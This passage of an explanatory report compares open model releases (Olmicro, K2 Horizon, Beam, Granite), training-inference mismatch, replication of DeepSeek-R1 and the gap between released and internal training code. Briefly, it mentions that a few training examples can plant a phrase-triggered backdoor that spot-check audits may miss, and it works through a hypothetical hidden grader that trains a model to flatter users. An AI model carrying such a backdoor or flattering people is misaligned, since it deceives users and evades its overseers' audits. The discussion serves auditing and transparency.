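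Reflection AI published Beam's weights on 16 October, which Deutscher's headline calls open-sourcing. The release's training code consists of fine-tuning templates, and the company promised more templates for self-distillation, in which Beam improves using its own output. Deutscher lists no pretraining code, data pipelines or training data. Such announcements use "recipe" in different senses. IFM's recipe records how it trained K2 Horizon, while Beam's recipes show customers how to train a finished model further.

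| | Olmicro | K2 Horizon | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-processing code | Not listed separately | All pipelines | Not listed |
| Pretraining code | Yes | Yes (xLLM) | Not listed |
| Code for later training | Not listed separately | Yes (RL360 for reinforcement learning) | Fine-tuning templates |
| Evaluation | Results | Code | Tools for testing customised versions |
| Serving | Not listed | Settings for two public engines | Settings for several engines, fast GPU code, a small drafting model |
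| Checkpoints | Throughout training | Every stage | Final model at several precisions |
| Training logs | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

Serving software is the strongest part of Beam's release and the weakest part of Olmicro's announcement. A company that wants to use a model may well prefer Beam's package. But the templates are of limited help to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, because Reflection AI made most of the relevant choices before a customer could run the templates.

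### What each kind of code lets an outsider do

Inference code helps explain what happens to a single request, and training code helps explain how the model came to respond as it does. The serving software is a sensible place to look if Claude suddenly inserts Thai characters into an English answer. But if a model confidently makes up references in every app and on every provider's servers, the cause is more likely to be in the graders or training data.

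| What an outsider wants to do | With inference code | With training code |
|---|---|---|
| Run the developer's model | Only with the weights | Only with the weights and an inference program |
| See the layout of the network | Yes, if the dimensions are included | Yes, if the configuration is included |
| See the system prompt and filters of a service | If the developer includes them | No |
| See what the developer rewarded | No | If it includes the graders and their settings |
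| Find the cause of a serving fault | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Find the cause of a learned habit | No | Possible causes, which need experiments to confirm |
| Train a new model by the same method | No | Yes, with suitable data and enough computers |

Training and inference code overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model must generate answers before the grader can score them. A complete training release therefore contains some inference code, though the version that generates training answers may differ from the one that serves customers. Within a single run, even small differences between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the model can matter. If one program gives each token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. Reflection AI put particular effort into avoiding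 such mismatches.

If a developer keeps its weights closed, outsiders would usually learn more from its training code than from its inference code, provided that the training code included the graders and settings. They can't do much with inference code without weights to load, but they can run training code on a small model. A university group could take the guessing grader, train small models with penalties of 0, 1 and 3, and measure how often each model answers "I don't know". The results would show what the method tends to produce, but the group would still have to test the developer's own model through its API to learn whether it behaves the same way. Repeating the whole training run would be far more expensive, and the result might not resemble the original.

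## Whether outsiders can recreate a model from its published code

For an outsider, "recreating" a model can mean three things, all of which require more than code. Exact reproduction means running the same code on the same data and getting bit-for-bit identical weights. Replication means building a model that behaves like the original within a stated tolerance, such as two points on a mathematics test. Reusing a method, the most modest of the three, means applying one published technique, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to a different model.

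| Needed besides code | Exact reproduction | Replication | Reuse of a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same data | Similar data | Any suitable data |
| Order of the data | The same order | Usually a minor matter | Not needed |
| Configuration | Every setting | The settings that affect results | A starting point |
| Random seeds | The same seeds | Ideally several, to measure chance variation | Ideally several |
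| Software versions | Identical | Compatible | Compatible |
| Hardware | Usually the same chips in the same arrangement | Enough for a model of similar size | Can be small |
| Money | At least the cost of the original final run | Varies widely | Often modest |
| Test of success | Compare the weights | Compare scores and behaviour | Compare results with and without the method |

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Training programs use these generators to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, so two runs with different seeds diverge from the first step.

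Reproducing a run exactly can also depend on details that look too trivial to publish. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, getting two runs of the reinforcement-learning system vime to match exactly requires uninstalling one software package, turning on deterministic modes in both the inference and training programs, and setting three more variables. One of these variables fixes the pattern in which the chips combine their results.

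### Why identical code can give different results

The order of additions can change a rounded total, so two tokens can swap ranks in the same way as the experts in K2 Horizon's router. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.04 to 10.0 four times. Each sum is 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If the machine adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 rounds to 10.2. If this total is one token's score and another token scores 10.1, the order of additions determines which token scores higher. Even at temperature zero, the model then picks a different token, and all the text after it can change too.

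*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying order of additions during inference mainly to changes in batch size. The program splits up its sums partly according to the size of the batch, so as to keep the whole chip busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times. The paper says this is mostly wrong for inference, since a server that gets exactly the same batch of requests twice will normally give the same results twice.

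Thinking Machines tested this with a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This result is better evidence than the count of 80, which applies to one prompt and one model, because the fix changed only the suspected cause and removed all of the variation.

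Keeping the order fixed makes the server slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. The paper treats exact reproducibility as an engineering problem that developers can solve if they accept some loss of speed.

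A model's replies can depend on the hardware as well as the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the same weights, prompts and software can give different replies on different types of GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traced some of the variation to the number of GPUs that share a model, because each GPU adds up its own portion before they combine the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results in its tests once the chip model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model were all fixed, except for some models stored as integers. An outsider who has the weights and code but doesn't know these conditions should therefore expect small differences,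 and can't tell from those alone whether the developer changed anything.

Training can enlarge such differences, since every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), repeated runs of one configuration with the same seed finished with losses that differed by up to about 0.02. At that gap, one model typically gives the correct token about 2% more probability than the other (e^0.02 ≈ 1.02). Few users would notice this, but in some less stable runs, the same tiny rounding differences determined whether training stalled at the start.

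AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, distinguishes fixed seeds, which make a run roughly repeatable on the same machine with little overhead, from bitwise determinism, which slows training. Fixed seeds are often enough for a developer comparing two ideas, but an outsider who wants to prove that certain weights came from certain code needs bitwise determinism.

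Developers have their own reasons to seek exactness in reinforcement learning, where a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights can ruin a training run. Thinking Machines trained one model three times. The reward collapsed partway through the run in which the mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly in the other two runs, one with a mathematical correction and one in which both programs gave bitwise identical results. Work on this problem has continued with *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), whose goal is identical results even when the computation is divided among chips in different ways.

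### A training run that anyone can check

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn, is the most thorough demonstration so far. It describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, whose training steps give the same result on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Most "deterministic modes" guarantee the same result only when a program is rerun on the same machine.

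To get this result, Gensyn wrote a library of mathematical operations that remove each source of variation:

- The library adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware.
- Some chips multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others round twice. The library always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes the other chips do so too.
- Different chips turn the same seed into different random numbers. The library computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

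The order of the data needed a similar fix. In ordinary training software, changing the number of machines changes which documents share a batch. Gensyn defined one stream of text that depends only on the seed and the list of data, and divided it among the machines. Someone with a single GPU can therefore rebuild the batch that 48 GPUs processed together, redo the calculation piece by piece, and compare the result with the published one.

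A match shows that the declared code and data produced the declared change in the weights, but not that the data was good. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audited model can still be biased, though auditors know exactly which data it learned from. They also call the library proprietary, which is a drawback in an audit tool because a fault in it could affect the original run and the replay in the same way. The release covers only pretraining, and nobody has yet published an equivalent for the many stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning behind a commercial assistant.

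The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors, about five times longer than it would have taken with ordinary training software on the same machines. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on a tenth as many tokens as a comparable one from Ai2 and scores lower on benchmarks. Gensyn expects to remove some of the overhead, but a company racing to release its next model is unlikely to accept a slowdown close to fivefold.

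### The attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1

Most outsiders aim for replication instead. The best-documented case began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper but left out some training details. Within months, many groups had reached comparable results with open data, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

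One of these groups, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, described in *DAPO* (2025) how it tried to reproduce a smaller experiment by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had applied R1's reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The group trained the same base model with the published algorithm, GRPO, and its first attempt scored 30%.

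In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in this case), and a grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. The training code then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer scores exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. Such questions became more common as the model improved. The group therefore changed the program to discard them and keep drawing new ones until the batch was full, which was the last and most valuable of several changes.

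| Version (each adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| First attempt with GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Count every token equally, so long answers matter more | 42% |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own result | 47% |

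The group beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Each gain in the table depends partly on the order in which the group added the changes, so the table is a poor guide to how much any single change helped. Together, the changes account for 20 percentage points, and a short description of the algorithm could easily leave out any of them. The group suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted something critical.

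The result doesn't show whether DeepSeek used the same fixes or quite different ones that worked about as well. The group replicated only a score, and it started from a base model that Alibaba had already pretrained. Pretraining is by far the larger part of the work. The group's most lasting contribution may be the training code and roughly 17,000 mathematics questions it published, which others can reuse.

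Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild the whole process of training DeepSeek's R1. Its *Open R1* project has three steps: recreate the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, repeat the reinforcement learning, and then go from a base model to a finished one. The project completed the first step in May 2025, and a year later its page still listed that as the latest news.

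For the first step, the team collected 350,000 worked solutions written by R1 and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* lists the seed, the learning rate, the batch size and the version of every major software package, so others can repeat this step closely. The scores below are percentages, and the last three columns all describe the same DeepSeek model.

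| Test | Hugging Face's replica | DeepSeek's model, measured alongside it | DeepSeek's model, measured separately by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

The replica is clearly worse than DeepSeek's model only on MATH-500. On AIME and GPQA, its small leads are well within the variation between measurements of DeepSeek's model. Those measurements differ even though the weights are identical, probably because DeepSeek didn't state how many answers it averaged for each test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to publish evaluation results with too little detail for others to reproduce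 them.

With a tolerance of two points, this replication would succeed on three tests and fail on the fourth, so anyone who claims to have replicated a model should state the tolerance in advance. The team also needed R1 to generate the training examples, so they copied a finished model's behaviour without having to discover how DeepSeek had produced it.

### AI agents that recreate results from papers

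The details developers leave out would matter less if AI agents could fill them in cheaply. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they picked one result in advance, set a tolerance and allowed up to 96 hours of H100 time. The agents got the paper and whatever its authors had released. A separate model graded the attempts from logs and outputs, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

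| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| No code (public data) | 15% |

Each group has only 33 or 34 papers. For the strongest agent overall, the difference between the first two groups could be chance, but its fall from 41% to 12% on papers without code probably isn't. Authors who publish code may also write clearer papers, which could explain part of the difference. But 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the authors' own main program, compared with just over half of the failures, which suggests that having it helped.

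Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of the cost, and the best current agents would probably do better. Attempts seldom failed for lack of computing time, and those that failed used 29% of their allowance on average. The most common mistake was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Each attempt cost about $12, which works out to $66 per confirmed success.

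The agents may not have caused all of the failures. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Without a human attempt on the same machines, nobody can tell whether the cause was the agent, random variation or the original paper. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

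The experiments were tiny by industry standards, and attempts at the larger ones succeeded less often. Only one of 48 attempts succeeded in the group with the largest budget, perhaps because those papers more often needed a full training run.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser kind of replication. Agents had an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate a blacked-out figure from a well-known paper. Most of the original experiments were far too large for this, so the agents had to design smaller ones that still tested the papers' claims. A 27-billion-parameter model, trained on such tasks and directing GPT-5.5 as its programmer, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alone on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. The grader scored the quality of each attempt, including its honesty and use of resources,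 so the 60% is not the share of figures recreated correctly.

Falck and colleagues describe a paper as a compressed record of the research behind it, and say a replicator has to recover the missing choices by experiment. Agents good at this would make incomplete releases more useful, but the agents would still need computing hardware to run the experiments and data similar to the original.

### The price of repeating a commercial run

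IBM has published unusually good figures on cost. Wan and colleagues gave it 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers that IBM submitted to the index, the company puts the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B at 832,102 H100-hours. At IBM's assumed price of $2.25 an hour,

832,102 × $2.25 ≈ $1.9 million.

At the throughput IBM measured, 6.8 × 10^17 operations per GPU-hour, the total is 5.66 × 10^23 operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives nearly the same total for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23.

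IBM reports that training took 120 days, but 832,102 GPU-hours on its 768 GPUs comes to about 45 days of continuous use. Pauses, restarts or other projects using some of the machines could explain the difference. Someone who planned to repeat the run from the GPU-hours alone might badly underestimate how long it would take.

The final pretraining run was also a small part of the cost. IBM estimates that the whole model cost about $10 million, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for later training. These estimates are based on GPU-hours, so they exclude salaries. An outsider who received the finished data and the settings could skip the first two items, which make up 60% of the total, but one with only the training code would still need to do both.

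The public can't get all of Granite's training data, although IBM gave an outside auditor access to it. IBM lists its public datasets with links and names the four companies that license data to it, including the engineering association IEEE. It has also published a recipe for recreating its filtered version of a public web crawl. But IBM hasn't released some of the datasets it built itself. It still scored the point for data that outsiders can replicate, because the criterion covers only public and third-party data. So even IBM, the index's top scorer, hasn't released enough for outsiders to reproduce its model exactly, though a well-funded group could probably train a similar one.

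A frontier model would be far more expensive. At IBM's throughput and price, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 900 times as many as for Granite, would need

(5 × 10^26) / (6.8 × 10^17) ≈ 735 million GPU-hours,

735 million × $2.25 ≈ $1.7 billion.

That would take ten months on 100,000 processors. A skilled team might spend less, because IBM's throughput is about 19% of an H100's nominal speed, while the ordinary software that Gensyn used for comparison reached 40% on a single machine. Newer chips would also help. But if exact reproducibility made the run five times slower, as it did for Gensyn, the cost would exceed $8 billion. Very few organisations could afford either sum, and most of them are the developer's competitors.

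Closed-weight developers have another reason to prevent exact reproduction, because anyone who repeated the training run exactly would obtain the weights. A company that publishes its training code but intends to keep its weights private will therefore withhold the data, some of the configuration, or both. Outsiders who trained a similar model anyway could only compare the two models' answers to the same questions, since they would not have the original weights.

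### What smaller and partial reruns can establish

An outsider can repeat a small part of a training run for very little money. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and published a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes) for every step. Based on the speed Gensyn measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and more than two years to replay all of the roughly 85,000 steps, a count estimated from the run's usual batch size.

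Spot checks work well against large deceptions. If the developer secretly altered k of N steps and an auditor replays m steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one altered step is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If 1% of the training steps used undisclosed data, an auditor who replays 300 steps, which takes about 75 GPU-hours, has a 95% chance of finding one of them. The chance falls to about 0.35% if the developer altered only a single step. Missing that step could matter, because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Gensyn addresses this by having many volunteers each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run.

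Without bitwise reproducibility, an auditor has to accept any result within some tolerance, and a developer could hide a small change within that tolerance. Rerunning the training can still catch cruder problems. If the published code and data gave a loss of 2.5 but the developer had logged 2.1, rounding could not explain the gap.

Outsiders can also repeat a single stage of training when the developer has released checkpoints. A university group that can't afford pretraining might start from the published base model and repeat only the reinforcement learning, much as the replicators of DeepSeek's experiment did. If the group also has the questions and graders used in that stage, it could test whether the stage is enough to produce a behaviour such as flattery.

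The cheapest approach, as with the guessing grader, is to train small models by the published method. Suppose a developer says that its data filter keeps models from learning how to make a certain poison. If small models trained on the filtered data can still explain how to make it, the claim is doubtful. If they can't, the filter may have worked, or the small models may have been too weak to learn it, and a model a thousand times larger might piece the answer together from fragments that the filter missed. The outsider could train models of several sizes and look for a trend, but would still have to guess what the largest one could learn.

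If a closed-weight developer publishes its training code and configuration but no checkpoints or data, outsiders can only do small training runs. These runs can uncover bugs, but the published code could run perfectly and work as documented even if the company trained its commercial model with different code.

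## What it means for released code to match internal code

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each of 100 kinds of disclosure, including code access. According to the Stanford CRFM report on IBM, the index team asked whether each developer releases code "that allows third-parties to train and run the model". A note under this criterion reads: "The released code does not need to match the code used internally." The note doesn't define "match", and released code can match internal code in some respects but not others.

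### How IBM earned the point

The team wrote an example of a satisfactory answer for each criterion. In the one-sentence example for code access, a hypothetical developer links to training and inference code under an Apache 2.0 licence (which lets anyone use and change it), "enabling others to replicate our core pipeline", but doesn't mention what code it runs internally.

IBM says it contributes inference code for its Granite models to vLLM. For fine-tuning, it contributes to PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapting a model by training a small number of weights. For pretraining, it links to open-lm-engine, a public project it describes as an "open sourced version" of the code that pretrained Granite. It also publishes the architecture's settings in configuration files and a technical report.

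The team gave IBM the point for releasing "representative code for model training along with the relevant configuration", as well as code for inference and fine-tuning. Representative code follows the same method as the internal code but is not identical to it, and IBM's answer doesn't show how far the two differ. IBM also doesn't mention code for reinforcement learning in its answer, though it lists reinforcement learning elsewhere in the report as the last of its four training stages.

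Wan and colleagues gave the point to none of the other 12 companies, although four of them (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) also publish the weights of their flagship models. The team scored only companies, so it left out nonprofits such as Ai2, whose Olmo releases would have been obvious candidates.

Wan and colleagues describe the criterion more strictly in their paper than the team does in the note, saying that the group of criteria containing it covers access to "the code used to train the model". Someone who read only the paper could easily assume that IBM had published the exact code that trained Granite. IBM may have, but the point it received isn't evidence of that. Two team members independently scored each answer based on what the company had disclosed, and they could apply the rule without seeing any internal code.

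It is unclear how the criterion applies to a closed-weight developer. Nobody outside the company could run its model without the weights, so a strict scorer might withhold the point. A generous scorer might award it, because the example answer offers only a pipeline that others can replicate and the index has a separate criterion for open weights. None of the eight closed-weight companies got the point in 2025.

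### Four respects in which code can match

- **Identity:** the released files are the same as the internal ones.
- **Completeness:** the developer has left out nothing material, meaning nothing that would change a reader's conclusions.
- **Currency:** the released version is the one behind the model or service that the reader wants to know about.
- **Equivalence:** the released and internal code give the same results from the same data and configuration.

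Equivalence depends on what someone measures. Write T for the internal training code, T′ for the released code, D for the data and c for the configuration. Let m be a measurement of the finished model, such as its score on a mathematics test. The two programs are equivalent for m, within a tolerance ε, if

|m(T(D, c)) − m(T′(D, c))| ≤ ε.

Results vary by chance, so a fair comparison would need several runs of each program. Programs can also be equivalent for one measurement but not for another. If both produce models that score 80% in mathematics, but only one of the models flatters its users, the programs are equivalent for someone who needs correct mathematics but not for someone who studies flattery.

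Four invented releases show how the respects come apart:

| Release | Identity | Completeness | Currency | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewrite that trains an equally good model | No | Depends on what the rewriters left out | Yes, if they worked from the current version | Yes for the scores compared, otherwise unknown |
| Exact code with one grader removed | Yes, for the published files | No | Yes | Not for behaviour that the grader affected |
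| Exact code, six months old | Only with the old version | Yes, for the old version | No | Depends on the changes since |
| Exact code with secret configuration | Yes | No, if configuration counts as code | Yes | Outsiders can't test it |

Engineers who rewrite a program for publication tend to write what it was supposed to do, and so leave out its mistakes. Suppose a company accidentally penalised a commercial model's written reasoning, as Google did in its small experiment. A tidy public version would naturally apply the penalty to the answer alone. It might train a model with the same benchmark scores, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the company had never penalised reasoning. The engineers could mislead readers without meaning to, and could also add new mistakes, like the one in DeepSeek's demo code for V3.2-Exp.

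**The missing grader.** Imagine that a company scores answers with

r = correctness + 0.2 × engagement,

where correctness is 0 or 1 and a second grader rates, from 0 to 1, how likely the user is to keep chatting. The company publishes everything except the second grader. Now take two correct replies, a plain one with an engagement rating of 0.1 and a flattering one with 0.9. The released code gives both a score of 1. With GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question, the model learns nothing from a tie.

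The internal code gives the plain reply 1.02 and the flattering one 1.18. The mean is 1.10 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so GRPO assigns −1 to the plain reply and +1 to the flattering one. It would assign the same values if one reply were wrong and the other right. On questions that the model already answers correctly, a grader with a small weight can therefore influence training as much as correctness does on harder ones. A reader of the release would conclude that the company rewards only correct answers, and comparing the published files with the internal ones would reveal no difference.

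Released code may match an old version of the internal code but not the current one. Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround for the dropped-token fault in August 2025. Someone using code from March to find the cause of Claude's odd answers that September would have seen the workaround and ruled out the actual problem. The same code would still have been accurate about the service in March. Whether code is current enough depends on the claim it supports, so a release needs to name the model and version. Versions are easy to mix up. The index team lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but IBM's report gives training compute for Granite 3.0 and inference speed for Granite 3.1.

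Published code usually includes default values, and if a company keeps its own configuration secret, readers may take the defaults for the real values. If the default penalty in the guessing grader were 1 but the company had set it to 0, a reader would expect a cautious model when the company had trained one to guess. The index team mentioned configuration in its reason for giving IBM the point, although the question doesn't require it, so it's hard to say whether code without configuration would have qualified.

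### Which differences would change a reader's conclusions

The share of identical lines is a poor measure of how well released code matches internal code. A million-line program with ten altered lines is 99.999% identical to the original, but one of those ten could determine whether a grader receives the model's reasoning. A few lines of text formatting caused most of Kimi K2's failed tool calls on vLLM. But a developer could omit from the release all of the software that restarts failed machines, and someone studying the model's behaviour would lose almost nothing.

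A better test is whether a reader with the internal code would answer their question differently. The result depends on the question:

| Difference from the internal code | Studying the cost of training | Studying the model's behaviour | Trying to reproduce the weights exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables, removed comments | No effect | Small, unless the comments gave reasons | No effect |
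| No software for recovering from failures | Large | Usually none | Small |
| Numbers added in a different order | Small | Usually none, though it can make reinforcement learning fail | Large |
| A missing grader | Usually small | Large | Large |
| A hidden threshold for filtering data | Small | Can be large | Large |

Only the developer can apply this test properly, because outsiders don't have the internal code. But the developer's staff may consider a file unimportant even though a critic would look for it first. A list of omissions, even with only a few words on each, such as "one grader, which rated tone", would let readers decide which gaps matter.

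### Code that changes during a run

The idea of a match assumes that a model has one internal program behind it. Training can take months, though, and engineers fix faults along the way. If they correct a mistake in week five and continue from the latest checkpoint, two versions of the code have shaped the weights:

w = T₂(T₁(w₀, D₁, c₁), D₂, c₂).

Here w₀ is the starting weights, and T₁ and T₂ are the code before and after the correction. A company that published only T₂ could truthfully say it had released the exact code it was using when training ended, but a reader who wanted to know what the network learned in the first month would have the wrong program. The company could avoid this by publishing the history of changes along with the training steps that each version ran. Most programming teams already keep such a history, so the extra work would mainly be adding the step numbers.

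Serving code can also exist in several versions at once. For example, the wrong setting that put Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's English answers affected Claude only when it ran on Google's chips. If Anthropic had published the exact code it used on Nvidia's chips, readers would not have found the error there.

### Two engines that give different probabilities

Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate answers (a generation engine, such as vLLM or SGLang) and another to update the weights (a training engine, such as Megatron or FSDP). Both load the same weights, but they often give the same token different probabilities because they use different low-level routines.

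*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The generation engine started a sentence with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training engine assigned a probability of about 56% to a colon and a line break where the generation engine wrote "that". Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both engines. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the average difference was also small, but in extreme cases one engine gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

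The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because the two engines can send a token to different experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. SGLang generated about 20 million tokens in answer to 2,048 mathematics problems, and Megatron then processed the same text. The routers chose different experts about 10% of the time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

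Ma and colleagues measured the overall gap by averaging

r − 1 − log r

over all tokens, where r is the training engine's probability divided by the generation engine's. The result is zero if the engines agree completely. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.0006 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, an ordinary dense model, in which every token passes through the whole network. For comparison, the average would also be 0.0015 if the training engine gave one token in 200 twice the probability and the engines agreed on all the others. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron reuse the experts that SGLang had picked, the gap fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore explains most of the difference between the two kinds of model, at least for these two engines.

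A measurement from September 2026 shows which tokens the engines disagree on most. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the engines' log-odds:

ε = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)),

where p is the training engine's probability for a token and q is the generation engine's. In the mixture-of-experts model they examined, the typical size of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was, but the same ε changes an uncertain probability much more than a confident one. With ε = 1, a token that gets 50% from the training engine gets only 27% from the generation engine, while one that gets 99% still gets 97%. The engines therefore differ most where the model is undecided, for example between two ways of starting a proof. In a dense model, Yu and colleagues found only small gaps, of a size that rounding could explain.

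*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests how such gaps affect training by comparing two training runs of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that use the same simple algorithm. Ordinary vLLM generated the answers in one run, and a custom engine built to match the training engine bit for bit generated them in the other.

| | Ordinary vLLM, before decline | Ordinary vLLM, after decline | Matching engine |
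|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Reward on AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

Since the team changed only the generation engine, this is strong evidence that the disagreement caused the decline. The team worked mostly on mathematics, so the effect might differ on other tasks. In tests with a smaller model, a careful combination of corrections, which limit or discard the most suspicious samples, came close to the result with matching engines.

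A reinforcement-learning run can fail even with a company's exact training engine, graders and settings if it uses a different generation engine. Someone whose run failed this way might conclude that the company's method doesn't work or that the company had hidden something. To prevent this, the code release has to specify both engines and any correction for differences between them.

The name of a correction may not be enough to reproduce it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two versions of "routing replay". In the first, the training engine reuses the experts it chose earlier. In the second, it uses the experts the generation engine chose, so the two engines match. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the second version as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable.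 A reader who implemented the wrong version could get quite different results.

Developers can also prevent the disagreement between training and inference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* used the same low-level routines in vLLM and FSDP and got identical probabilities for every token, even though vLLM split the model across four GPUs and FSDP didn't. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek built routines meant to make pretraining, later training and inference agree bit for bit, with little loss of speed.

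A developer with such a system could reasonably be held to strict equivalence. For other developers, a natural tolerance is the gap between their own training and inference engines, since released code within that gap is as close to the internal code as those engines are to each other. But gaps of this size ruined the run with ordinary vLLM, so these developers should also report how large their gap is.

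### Why DeepSeek didn't publish its inference engine

In April 2025, DeepSeek explained why it had decided against publishing its whole internal inference engine. The engine had started as a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier, and DeepSeek had customised it so heavily for its own models that other people would find it hard to extend. It also depended on internal software, such as the tools that manage DeepSeek's machines. The company said its small research team lacked the time to maintain a large public project. It promised instead to release reusable parts as separate libraries, contribute improvements to existing projects, and work with those projects before each launch so that new models would run well from the first day.

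One contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, wrote that other groups had given similar explanations. In the contributor's experience, groups that develop software privately and publish it only at the end always struggle to make it useful to others. The contributor still welcomed the plan because DeepSeek had recognised the problem and intended to release more of its code.

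DeepSeek's reasons for keeping the engine private are convincing when applied to people who want to use it, but weaker for an auditor who only wants to read it. An auditor doesn't need bug fixes, and doesn't need to extend the engine to other models or install it on a cluster. DeepSeek could have published a frozen copy marked "unsupported", after checking it for passwords and for code that belongs to others. The statement doesn't mention safety or trade secrets as a reason for keeping the engine private.

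DeepSeek's alternative, contributing routines to vLLM, is probably better for users, who get working code that other people maintain. But it makes the released code less likely to match DeepSeek's internal code. Once DeepSeek has contributed a routine, the vLLM team can change it, while DeepSeek may change its own copy in a different way. After a year, neither team may know exactly how the two versions differ.

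### Should the index require a match?

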